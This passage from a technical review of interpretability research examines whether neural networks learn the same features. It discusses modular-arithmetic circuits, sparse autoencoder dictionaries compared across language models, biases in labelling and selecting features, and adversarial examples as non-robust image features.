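The second factor is the Clock score. The first doesn't depend on *c*, so it never changes which candidate scores highest, but it can shrink its lead over the others. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which gives no direction, and the first factor is zero for *k* = 1. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

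The Clock and Pizza formulas are easy to mistake for each other because they have a correlation of about 0.9 over all inputs and candidates. For each of three circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which might have seemed like decent confirmation if it had been the only formula tested.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by testing predictions on which they differ. The right answer's score should depend on *a* − *b* under Pizza but not under Clock, and this dependence was much clearer in the second network. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input's position. Under Pizza, the responses to the two inputs should be identical because the network uses only their midpoint. On a scale where 1 means the two responses always point the same way, the second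 network scored 0.99 and the first 0.33.

### One algorithm behind the variants

Later work has tried to reunite these algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all the networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from several remainders, each of which narrows the answer down to a coset. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and a handful of frequencies are enough to identify the answer.

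This description fitted networks of several designs and depths, but it is deliberately abstract and does not specify how a network computes each part. The features also differ more than the shared algorithm suggests. Networks with one layer of neurons and no trainable embedding learn all the available frequencies, of which there are 29 for addition modulo 59. Adding an embedding or more layers reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Their evidence supports weak universality in modular addition, but they only conjecture that it extends to all groups.

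In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks share the same representation. They re-examined published networks of both kinds and plotted the inputs to neurons with the same frequency. Both kinds gave a filled disc, as Pizza predicts, whereas a pure Clock should give a ring. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the pure Clock does not arise naturally. Zhong and colleagues had instead measured how the final scores respond to changes in the inputs, so both sets of results may be right. Networks of a further design, which kept the two inputs separate, learned a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universal because a disc is a flattened version of the doughnut, but the two would differ under a strict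 comparison of features.

Theory now explains part of why trained networks agree in some respects and vary in others. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a simplified network almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if that is different), and that the random starting weights determine which one. For groups such as modular addition, where the order of the elements doesn't matter, every nontrivial representation is equally likely. This fits weak universality, in which the group determines the possible representations and the random seed determines which of them a network learns. The proof assumes that neurons square their summed inputs and that training covers every pair of elements, so it does not directly apply to the networks in the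 coset dispute. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), the order of learning depends on how the inputs encode the group, at least in a related setting.

Some networks learn more similar solutions than the 2023 results suggested. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated from the combination table of S5 alone that a network had two equally small subspaces in which it could solve the task. All 20 training runs without intervention favoured the same one, which belongs to the representation behind the coset circuit. A random start puts about 13% of the input weights' strength in each subspace. But when they raised the other subspace's starting share to only 18%, all ten networks tested switched to it.

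### Without a list of candidates

In these studies, a targeted search that confirmed the expected explanation did not rule out a rival explanation in which the network used the same features differently. Researchers made progress when they had two explanations and found a measurement for which each predicted a different result, such as the effect of *a* − *b* on the scores. Large models present the same problem, as with the two circuits that researchers cannot distinguish using the usual induction score.

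The rival is much harder to find in a large model. Stander and colleagues could inspect every input and try every subgroup, and they still found the project difficult. Most language tasks have no complete list of inputs or subgroups to work through, and Jeong and colleagues' predicted subspace is undefined where a task has no algebraic structure. Even on a group task, placing an ordinary encoder before the network made their prediction no better than a random subspace of the same size. Guarantees of accuracy are also hard to scale up. Researchers cannot check every input to a language model, so they would need shorter proofs, and *Compact Proofs* reports that these tend to guarantee nothing unless researchers put more understanding into them.

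Researchers can still copy Wu and colleagues' control by running a test on a network for which they know the explanation is false. If that network also passes, passing the test is weak evidence for the explanation.

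## Features learned by sparse autoencoders and matched across language models

Researchers who compare language models have no ready-made list of candidate features like the one for group tasks. A sparse autoencoder provides a list by turning a model's activations into thousands or millions of features, each of which researchers can look for in another model. The list includes features spread over many neurons, which single-neuron matching mostly misses, and nobody has to name a feature before matching it. But people still tune the autoencoders, filter the matches, search for examples and check the labels, and at each step they can favour features they recognize.

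### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder takes the vector of activations *x* that a model produces at one token. Its encoder computes an activation $f_i$ for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

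Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and *c* to reduce the average, over many tokens, of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by *λ*. The penalty includes the length of each direction so that the autoencoder cannot avoid it by rescaling. Fixing the strength of the patterns served the same purpose in Olshausen and Field's program. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this loss on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Its three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 in each were active per token.

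That program searched for the best coefficients for every image patch, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one pass. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred the autoencoder, although it is the weaker method, partly because a thorough search might recover features that the model cannot access. The autoencoder's encoder is only about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

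The method counts as unsupervised because the loss contains no labels, descriptions or lists of concepts. Training favors features that help reconstruct the activations while keeping the sparsity penalty low. But researchers choose the dictionary size and the value of *λ*, and they need a way to judge the resulting dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues could not find a single satisfactory measure, so they used several signs, including whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection. Templeton and colleagues relied on the loss, but they trusted it partly because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features. The researchers would probably have rejected a dictionary that reconstructed the activations accurately but had features they could not interpret. What people can recognize can therefore affect which features are in the dictionary before anyone matches them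 across models.

The penalty also removes weak features. Suppose a single feature with strength *s* is present and its direction has length 1. If the autoencoder records the strength as *f*, the loss is $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if *s* is less than *λ*/2. With *λ* at 0.4, the autoencoder would ideally record a strength of 3 as 2.8 and a strength of 0.1 as 0.

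### Two small models with different seeds

Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers on the same data with different seeds. Each had a single layer of 512 neurons, which the researchers expanded into a dictionary of 4,096 features. For every feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated best with its own over about 41 million tokens. The median of these best correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons.

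This comparison covers the whole dictionary, and nobody chose features for their meaning at any point, so it is some of the best evidence for shared features in language models. But a correlation of 0.72 means that one feature accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, and some of the agreement is due to chance, as it is when researchers match single neurons.

A low correlation does not prove that the second model lacks the feature, because larger dictionaries often split a feature into more specific ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If a rare feature splits into *k* equally common pieces that never occur together, the correlation of each piece with the whole is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two pieces and 0.30 for eleven. Two models could therefore represent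 San Francisco identically and still have weakly correlated features because their dictionaries divide it differently.

Bricken and colleagues also studied a few features in more detail, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters). They chose these features before matching and said they had "cherry-picked" ones that would be easier to analyze. A short program can check whether text is in Arabic script, but not whether it concerns a fantasy game. All the features they studied closely recurred in the second model. The Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its match, well above the median of 0.72. This is only one example, but a reader who saw just the closely studied features could get too favourable an impression of the whole dictionary.

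The Arabic feature also shows why dictionaries are useful even to someone who knows what to look for. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a search for an Arabic neuron would have failed even though the model represents Arabic script fairly cleanly.

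Two features can be active on the same text without having the same effect. The correlation between the Arabic pair's effects on the logits was only 0.23, though most of the disagreement was on tokens that neither feature affects much. Bricken and colleagues also weighted each feature's activations by its effect on the token that came next, and the result agreed well with comparing activations alone. This supports the simpler comparison for one-layer models, where a feature affects the output almost directly, but gives weaker support for larger models.

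They then compared their features with those in earlier studies and found matches for base64, hexadecimal numbers, text in capitals, French and German. This suggests that some features recur across different designs and methods. But this was another targeted search, because it could only match features that earlier researchers had noticed and described.

### Matching features in models of different sizes

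Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared larger models that differ in more than their seeds, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. They did not expect to find identical features. Instead, they proposed that matching features keep a similar arrangement, so that if one model's directions for "king" and "queen" are close together, the other's are too. They tested this in three steps:

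1. For each feature in one model, they found the feature in the other with the most similar activations on ordinary text.
2. They removed pairs that looked like poor matches. In the main results, they also removed pairs where several features had the same partner.
3. They compared the directions of the remaining features, taken together, in the two models.

For the last step, they used two measures that do not change if someone rotates one model's space. The first, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), looks for patterns across the features that are present in both sets of directions. It discards the minor dimensions of each set, finds the weighted mixes of the remaining dimensions that correlate best between the models, and averages those correlations. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures the distance between every two features in one model,

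$$D_{ij} = \lVert d_i - d_j\rVert,$$

and checks whether the distances rank in the same order in the other model.

The SVCCA score between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, but still far above the 0.0004 for random pairs. Similar activations do not guarantee such scores, since in some layers pairs with an average activation correlation of around 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03. The middle-layer scores are therefore evidence that some groups of features have a similar geometry in both models.

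The scores cover only the pairs that remained after the second step, typically about 20% of the total and just 7% in one comparison of Llama models. Lan and colleagues removed what they call non-concept features by dropping a pair if any of a feature's five strongest examples fell on punctuation, a space, a line break or a special marker. They also required the two features to share at least one keyword among their top five tokens. They thus selected features by apparent meaning after matching them but before scoring the match.

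In a test with two dictionaries for the same small model, using this filter to remove features that fired on full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features that fired on seven other, randomly chosen tokens left the score at 0.73.

Lan and colleagues give a good reason why the removed features may match badly, but it also raises a concern about the filter. A model often collects information about a sentence at its punctuation. A feature that fires on an exclamation mark after someone's name might represent names, while another that fires on the exclamation mark after "ate" might represent food. Their activations could correlate even though they mean different things. In that case, the filter improves the matches by removing meaningful features that are harder to recognize because their meaning isn't visible in the token where they fire.

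### Concept groups chosen by keyword

Lan and colleagues also tested whether groups of features with related meanings are arranged similarly in both models. They asked GPT-4 for lists of words related to topics such as nature and emotions, then removed ambiguous words by hand. They put a feature in a group if one of the group's words was among the five tokens that activated the feature most. This is a targeted search, since a feature has to fit a topic before the researchers score the group.

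The results for the third layer of Pythia-70M and the fifth layer of Pythia-160M were:

| Group | Features | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, shuffled pairs | RSA, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar (part of Time) | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
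| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The features in these groups are clearly arranged in partly similar ways across the two models. But the groups contain at most 361 different features, about 1.1% of the 32,768 in each dictionary. The two measures of similarity also give conflicting results, since country features have one of the highest SVCCA scores but one of the lowest RSA scores. In a comparison of two Gemma models, the country group did not score significantly higher than shuffled pairs.

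A keyword can also put a feature in the wrong group. Despite the check by hand, the list for emotions included "free" and "kind". In the smaller model, "free" was among the top tokens of four of the 24 emotion features, tied with "pain" for the most of any word. In the larger model, it was the most common keyword. Some of these features may well concern prices or liberty rather than feelings. They could still match correctly, but the high score for "emotions" would then partly reflect features unrelated to emotion.

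Lan and colleagues compared each topic group with shuffled versions of itself and with random sets of features of the same size. They did not compare it with equally large sets of other well-matched pairs, though they suggest this as a future test. The result shows that matched features in familiar topics have a similar geometry, but matched features outside those topics might be just as similar.

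They also tried the method on a Pythia-70M with random weights. Only about 1% of pairs remained, and the scores were very low, so training the language model seems to produce the shared geometry. But the difference in the number of pairs is smaller than it looks, because the autoencoders in this test were trained on 100 million tokens instead of roughly 8 billion. With so little autoencoder training, usually only 2–4% of pairs remained even for normal models. The share of features that "match" therefore depends on the quality of the dictionaries as well as on the models.

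Newer methods match features during training, so nobody selects features for meaning before the match. Crosscoders and the method in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* learn one dictionary of features for several models and give each feature a separate direction in each model. But the dictionary has a limited number of entries, and an entry that helps reconstruct the activations of two models is more useful than an entry that helps with only one. A shared dictionary may therefore leave out features specific to one model and make the models seem more alike. People also still have to decide which shared features to examine and describe.

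### Whether recurring features are easier to describe

Paulo and Belrose (2025) provide direct evidence on the link between recurrence and legibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. For one large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features had a close counterpart in a second autoencoder.

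The researchers matched features one to one by comparing their weights, without considering what the features meant. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same partner feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it separated 100 texts where the feature was active from 100 where it was not. The average score was 0.72 for dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

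Paulo and Belrose trained nine such dictionaries and counted how many contained each feature. Features that appeared in more dictionaries tended to have higher-scoring descriptions. In terms of the invented network with 1,000 features, this is evidence that $u_{\text{known}}$ is higher than $u_{\text{other}}$, at least if "known" means "easy to describe".

The link is far from perfect, though, because many features found in only one dictionary had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The closest available partner in another dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because the two scores were so different, so it is not typical. But it shows that a feature with a good description can be missing from a second dictionary.

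All nine dictionaries come from one model, so the underlying features are the same each time. The study therefore measures how reliably the method finds a feature, rather than how often separately trained models learn it. Features that an autoencoder finds reliably in one model will also be easier to match between models, so a similar link would probably appear in comparisons between models even if they had all the same features. Frequency may also explain part of the link, since the main comparison of scores does not hold it constant. The features that fired most often tended to appear in every dictionary and the rarest in only one, although a fair number of unshared features also fired often.

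The description score is also biased, since it can give higher values to features whose triggers are easy to see. It is still the most relevant evidence so far because it includes features that nobody was already interested in. A better study would train dictionaries on several separately trained models, match features between them, and compare the scores of shared and unshared features that activate equally often.

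### Searching a dictionary for expected content

In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million features were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues say they could not inspect them all, and describe how they searched for interesting ones.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers looked for a concept's features mainly by writing a prompt about the concept and checking which features responded most strongly. For "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features on the last word included one for that bridge and one for the word "bridge" in several languages. If a prompt mostly activated features for grammar or punctuation, they used a set of prompts and kept only the features active on all of them. They also added prompts without the concept and discarded any features active on those. In one case, they trained a simple classifier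 on examples of secure and insecure code to find features that distinguished the two.

Using prompts to find features is a sensible way to look for a known concept, but it turns an unsupervised list into a targeted search, because someone has to think of the concept before writing the prompt. A researcher who looked at five features per prompt would need at least 2.4 million prompts to see all 12 million features once. The features that made Templeton and colleagues' paper well known, such as those for deception, flattery and insecure code, mostly belong to topics that the researchers had reasons to look for. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of such features. The danger for research on universality is that another team will write similar prompts for another model, find similar features, and count this as evidence that the two dictionaries are alike.

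Some of the methods depend less on what the researchers expect to find. To study how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, they ranked features by their estimated effect on the answer "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". This highlighted features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Some of these would have been easy to miss in a ranking by activation, where the Lakers feature was only 70th and the California feature 97th. The researchers still had to choose the question, and they call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other prompts, the method often highlighted features that mainly described the input or the output.

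Random sampling avoids the bias that comes from choosing striking examples. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that the features were easier to describe on average. Unlike any collection of striking examples, this result supports the claim that typical features are easier to understand than typical neurons.

A fixed list was useful for one purpose, measuring what the dictionary lacked. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They could notice this gap only because they knew which boroughs to look for.

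### Why automatic labels favour narrow triggers

With millions of features to label, researchers leave most of the work to other language models. They typically show a model some texts that activate a feature, ask it to describe the feature, and then score how well it can use that description to predict the feature's activity on new texts. This is fairer than letting researchers pick their favourite features, but it works best for features whose function is clear from a few strong examples.

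Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, offer evidence about which features those are. They did not use an autoencoder but independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that looks for directions along which activations differ as much as possible from a bell curve. They measured the difference by excess kurtosis. If *z* is the activation along a direction, *μ* its mean and *σ* its standard deviation, then

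$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average of }(z-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4} - 3.$$

Features that activate rarely but strongly tend to have high excess kurtosis. A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of zero. A feature that is fully on for one token in 1,000 and off for the rest has a value of about 995, while one that is on for a fifth of all tokens has a value of only 0.25.

They then measured how much of the preceding text each component needs. For an example that strongly activates a component, they gave the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11, until the component was again among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis needed less text. The rank correlation was between −0.41 and −0.50 in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. These three components from GPT-2 small illustrate the range:

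| Component | Excess kurtosis | Average number of tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 298 | 1.0 |
| Language about video games | 31 | 3.2 |
| A repeat of an earlier section heading | 23 | 7.7 |

An earlier study of sparse autoencoders found that features with higher kurtosis get better scores from automatic labelling. Liu and Han suggest that context explains this. A feature that fires on "after" is easy to label because its top examples all contain that word. When a feature fires on repeated headings, the reason may be far back in the document or outside the excerpt that the labelling model is given. This explanation is plausible, but they treat it as a correlation, and the measurements of context come from ICA components rather than sparse autoencoder features.

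People can label many of the broader components if they work harder. Expert annotators examined 150 random components from the three models, wrote prompts that should and should not activate each one, and revised their labels based on the results. They labeled 127 of the components with high confidence. Around two thirds concerned words, short phrases or surface forms, but others tracked a topic, a genre or an earlier part of the text. A feature with a clear meaning may therefore get a low automatic score because of a short excerpt or careless testing. If researchers use such scores to choose which features to match, they will probably keep too many word detectors and too few features that depend on context.

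Automatic labels can also make a messy feature look tidy. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated part of the Claude study on Llama 3.1, using public autoencoders. They reproduced the basic results but also saw unusual activations and had difficulty distinguishing features on similar themes. They point out that a short description can hide such behaviour, as well as a feature's dependence on context. If two models each have a "coffee" feature, the shared label does not show whether both also respond to coffins. Their criticism of the Claude study assumes a weak form of universality, since they treat features in Llama as indicative of features in Claude, which they could not examine.

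The most interpretable features also need not be the most influential. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They compared each autoencoder's automatic interpretability score with how well its features could steer a model. They measured steering by how well the model wrote about a concept when they amplified the matching feature. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that in a random pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when the researchers kept only features that had a large effect on the model's next-word probabilities. Steering is an artificial test, and a model may use a feature in ways that amplifying it does not reveal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the features with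 the best labels contribute most to the model's behavior.

### What a dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder can only find features that fit its design. It treats each feature as a single direction that switches on and off separately from the others, with few on at once. If a model represents something in another way, the autoencoder will still produce a list of directions, and nothing in the list will look wrong. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) examines how autoencoders relate to the geometry of concepts.

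Features for the months of the year, for example, form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, according to studies cited by Lan and colleagues. An ordinary autoencoder dictionary has separate entries for points around the circle, as it does for the loop of curve features in InceptionV1. The circle seems to recur in all three models, but researchers have to look at several features together to see it. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if some features are nonlinear, different autoencoders may break them into straight pieces in different ways. That could hide a shared structure, much as a shift in the angles of curve detectors would.

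Another problem, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, is that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always appear together in the data. Merging them can even lower the penalty. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always appear together with a strength of 1. With separate entries, the penalty is 2*λ*. A single entry that points halfway between them needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about 1.41*λ*, and the reconstruction is equally good. If the pair also appears together in a second model's data, that model's autoencoder will probably merge them too. The merged feature would match very well across the models, although neither model uses it as a single feature.

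A match between dictionaries provides no evidence about activity that the dictionaries fail to capture. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Engels and colleagues call this remainder the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders. It may include weak features that the sparsity penalty removed, rare features for which the dictionary had no room, and structure that does not fit the autoencoders' assumptions.

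Rare concepts are especially likely to lack a feature. Templeton and colleagues searched for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that common ones almost always had a feature while rare ones often had none. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of active features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion active features. The dictionary therefore favours concepts that are common in the text, which are also more likely to be familiar to the people who read it.

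Incomplete dictionaries can make universality look weaker than it is. Suppose two models both have a feature for every London borough, but each dictionary includes only 60% of them, with independent omissions. Only 60% of the borough features in the first dictionary would then have a match in the second, although the models agree completely. If both dictionaries left out the same rare boroughs, the match would look perfect, but the comparison would not have tested the missing 40%.

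### Features nobody had specified

Despite these problems, a dictionary can reveal features that no list of targets would have included. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites, makes this case in its title. If a researcher already has labelled examples of a concept, a simple probe can look for it directly, so a dictionary is more useful for finding concepts that researchers would not have thought to label.

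Bricken and colleagues found a feature in each of two small models that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in some scientific citations, and predicts the full stop that follows. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.98. Their effects on the logits are negatively correlated overall, but that seems to matter little because both raise the logit of the full stop and the remaining differences look like noise. Nobody would have put this feature on a list of basic concepts of language. The researchers also learned from it that at least one token in every 10,000 in their data was an abbreviation for a PLOS journal.

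Bricken and colleagues were also surprised to find several base64 features in the dictionary, each for a distinct kind of base64 text, when they had known only of base64 neurons from earlier models. They compare this to the discovery of high-low frequency detectors and contrast it with approaches that look only for what researchers expect. A targeted search can also find something unexpected. When Templeton and colleagues examined a feature for hidden "backdoors" in software, they found it also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

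These discoveries are good evidence that the method can find features its users didn't expect. But people eventually understood all of them, as they did the high-low frequency detectors, so we can learn little from them about the features that remained puzzling. The base64 feature recurred so consistently that Bricken and colleagues began looking for it to check whether an autoencoder was working properly. That is a reasonable test for bugs, but if researchers discard dictionaries that fail it, the feature will appear in every dictionary they keep.

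## Shared features that people do not recognize

Legible examples such as curve detectors could understate or overstate universality, depending on how often features that nobody can name recur across networks. Measuring this requires a test that works without naming the features. Sparse autoencoders cannot settle the question, partly because they leave some of a model's activity unexplained. Image networks provide better evidence. Researchers have studied how these networks respond to humanly invisible changes to photographs, and have measured how well one network's activity predicts another's.

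### Training on labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these errors happen because networks learn patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't see. Researchers had mostly treated the errors as defects, caused for example by too little training data.

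They defined a feature as any function *f* that gives each image a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is also robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

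Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.3, and a permitted change to the image can always shift its value by 0.5. In the worst case its usefulness is −0.2, so it helps with ordinary images but counts toward the wrong answer on altered ones. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust. A feature with a usefulness of 0.8 would still have a usefulness of 0.3 after the same shift.

Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs:

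1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They adjusted the pixels very slightly to make an ordinary trained network classify the photograph as a cat.
3. They stored the altered photograph with the label "cat".
4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

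In one version, the new class was random for each image. In another, it followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "frog". The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
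|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network's 43.7% accuracy is well above the roughly 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, and guessing is a generous baseline. Under the fixed rule, everything a person can see points to the wrong answer, so a network that had learned only the visible features would call ordinary dogs "cats" and score close to zero. The new network could only have learned to recognize dogs from images of other classes that Ilyas and colleagues had altered towards "dog". The alterations must therefore contain something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of dogs, not just a quirk of the original network.

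The random version gave higher accuracy but is weaker evidence. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments on the work, including one by Gabriel Goh about visible features leaking into the alterations. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can shift it by 0.1 toward the assigned label. If the labels are random, images labelled "cat" average +0.1 and those labelled "dog" average −0.1, so a network could learn the visible feature from this small difference. If a fixed rule swaps the two labels, images labelled "cat" are all dogs and average −0.9, so the visible feature still has the wrong sign for the label. Goh showed that leakage contributes at least a little to the random result, and found no evidence that it affects the fixed-rule one.

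### Which patterns different networks share

The experiment shows only that a network can learn these patterns from images altered to contain them. The evidence that separately trained networks pick up the same patterns from ordinary photographs comes from transfer. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, including networks with a different architecture.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether shared non-robust features could explain transfer. They trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, using the fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures make a small sample, but Preetum Nakkiran added another case. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify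 ordinary photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reported that this result fits the same trend. They also accepted that some adversarial examples come from quirks of a single network, which they call bugs, and said they had never meant to rule this out.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured where each adversarial example falls between a shared pattern and a bug. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their seeds, and averaged the four networks' predictions. If *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one and $\tilde f$ the average prediction, the score is

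$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average JS between ordinary images of the two classes}}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means the alteration affected the other networks as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means it fooled only the attacked network. When Crawford and colleagues allowed only tiny alterations, a sizeable share of the successful ones were bugs. With larger alterations, most affected the other networks too.

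The bugs, which were designed not to transfer, were also more fragile. Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, as they had done with images in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, compared with only 4% for the bugs. The network labelled the bugs correctly 86% of the time.

This is good evidence that networks with different seeds share some of their sensitivity to invisible changes. But we can't use it to calculate a recurrence rate, because Crawford and colleagues assume that networks with different seeds rely on the same predictive patterns. If only one network had learned a pattern that genuinely predicts the class, the pattern would look like a bug under their score.

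### Networks trained without labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested only networks trained to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, added three other kinds of training: matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They used features extracted from networks trained on labels to build two versions of CIFAR-10, one meant to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust ones. After training a network on each version, they measured how well a simple classifier could label images using what the network had learned.

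They divided each accuracy by what the same training method achieved on the original photographs, then took the lowest ratio across the four methods. It was 0.79 for robust features but only 0.31 for non-robust ones. When models were trained only on labels, the figures from Ilyas and colleagues' data had been nearly equal, at 0.85 and 0.82. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

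Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training and not "real" features. That is a strict standard, since a pattern can help many networks classify photographs without helping them fill in missing patches. Still, Olah and colleagues defined universality as recurrence "across models and tasks", and non-robust features do much worse than robust ones across tasks. If robust features are roughly the ones people recognize, this is evidence that the features people don't recognize recur less often. However, Li and colleagues measured the usefulness of each group as a whole, and a few very useful features could count for more than many weak ones.

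### Invisible patterns that might still have names

A pattern that is too faint to see may still be easy to describe. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird (2021)* argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and may be more interpretable than the perturbations suggest. Some could be ordinary features that are present only very faintly. In the published discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer pointed out that networks can learn to classify images from the high-frequency part (the finest detail) alone. People cannot recognize much in such images, but they can at least partly describe what the networks use as fine detail.

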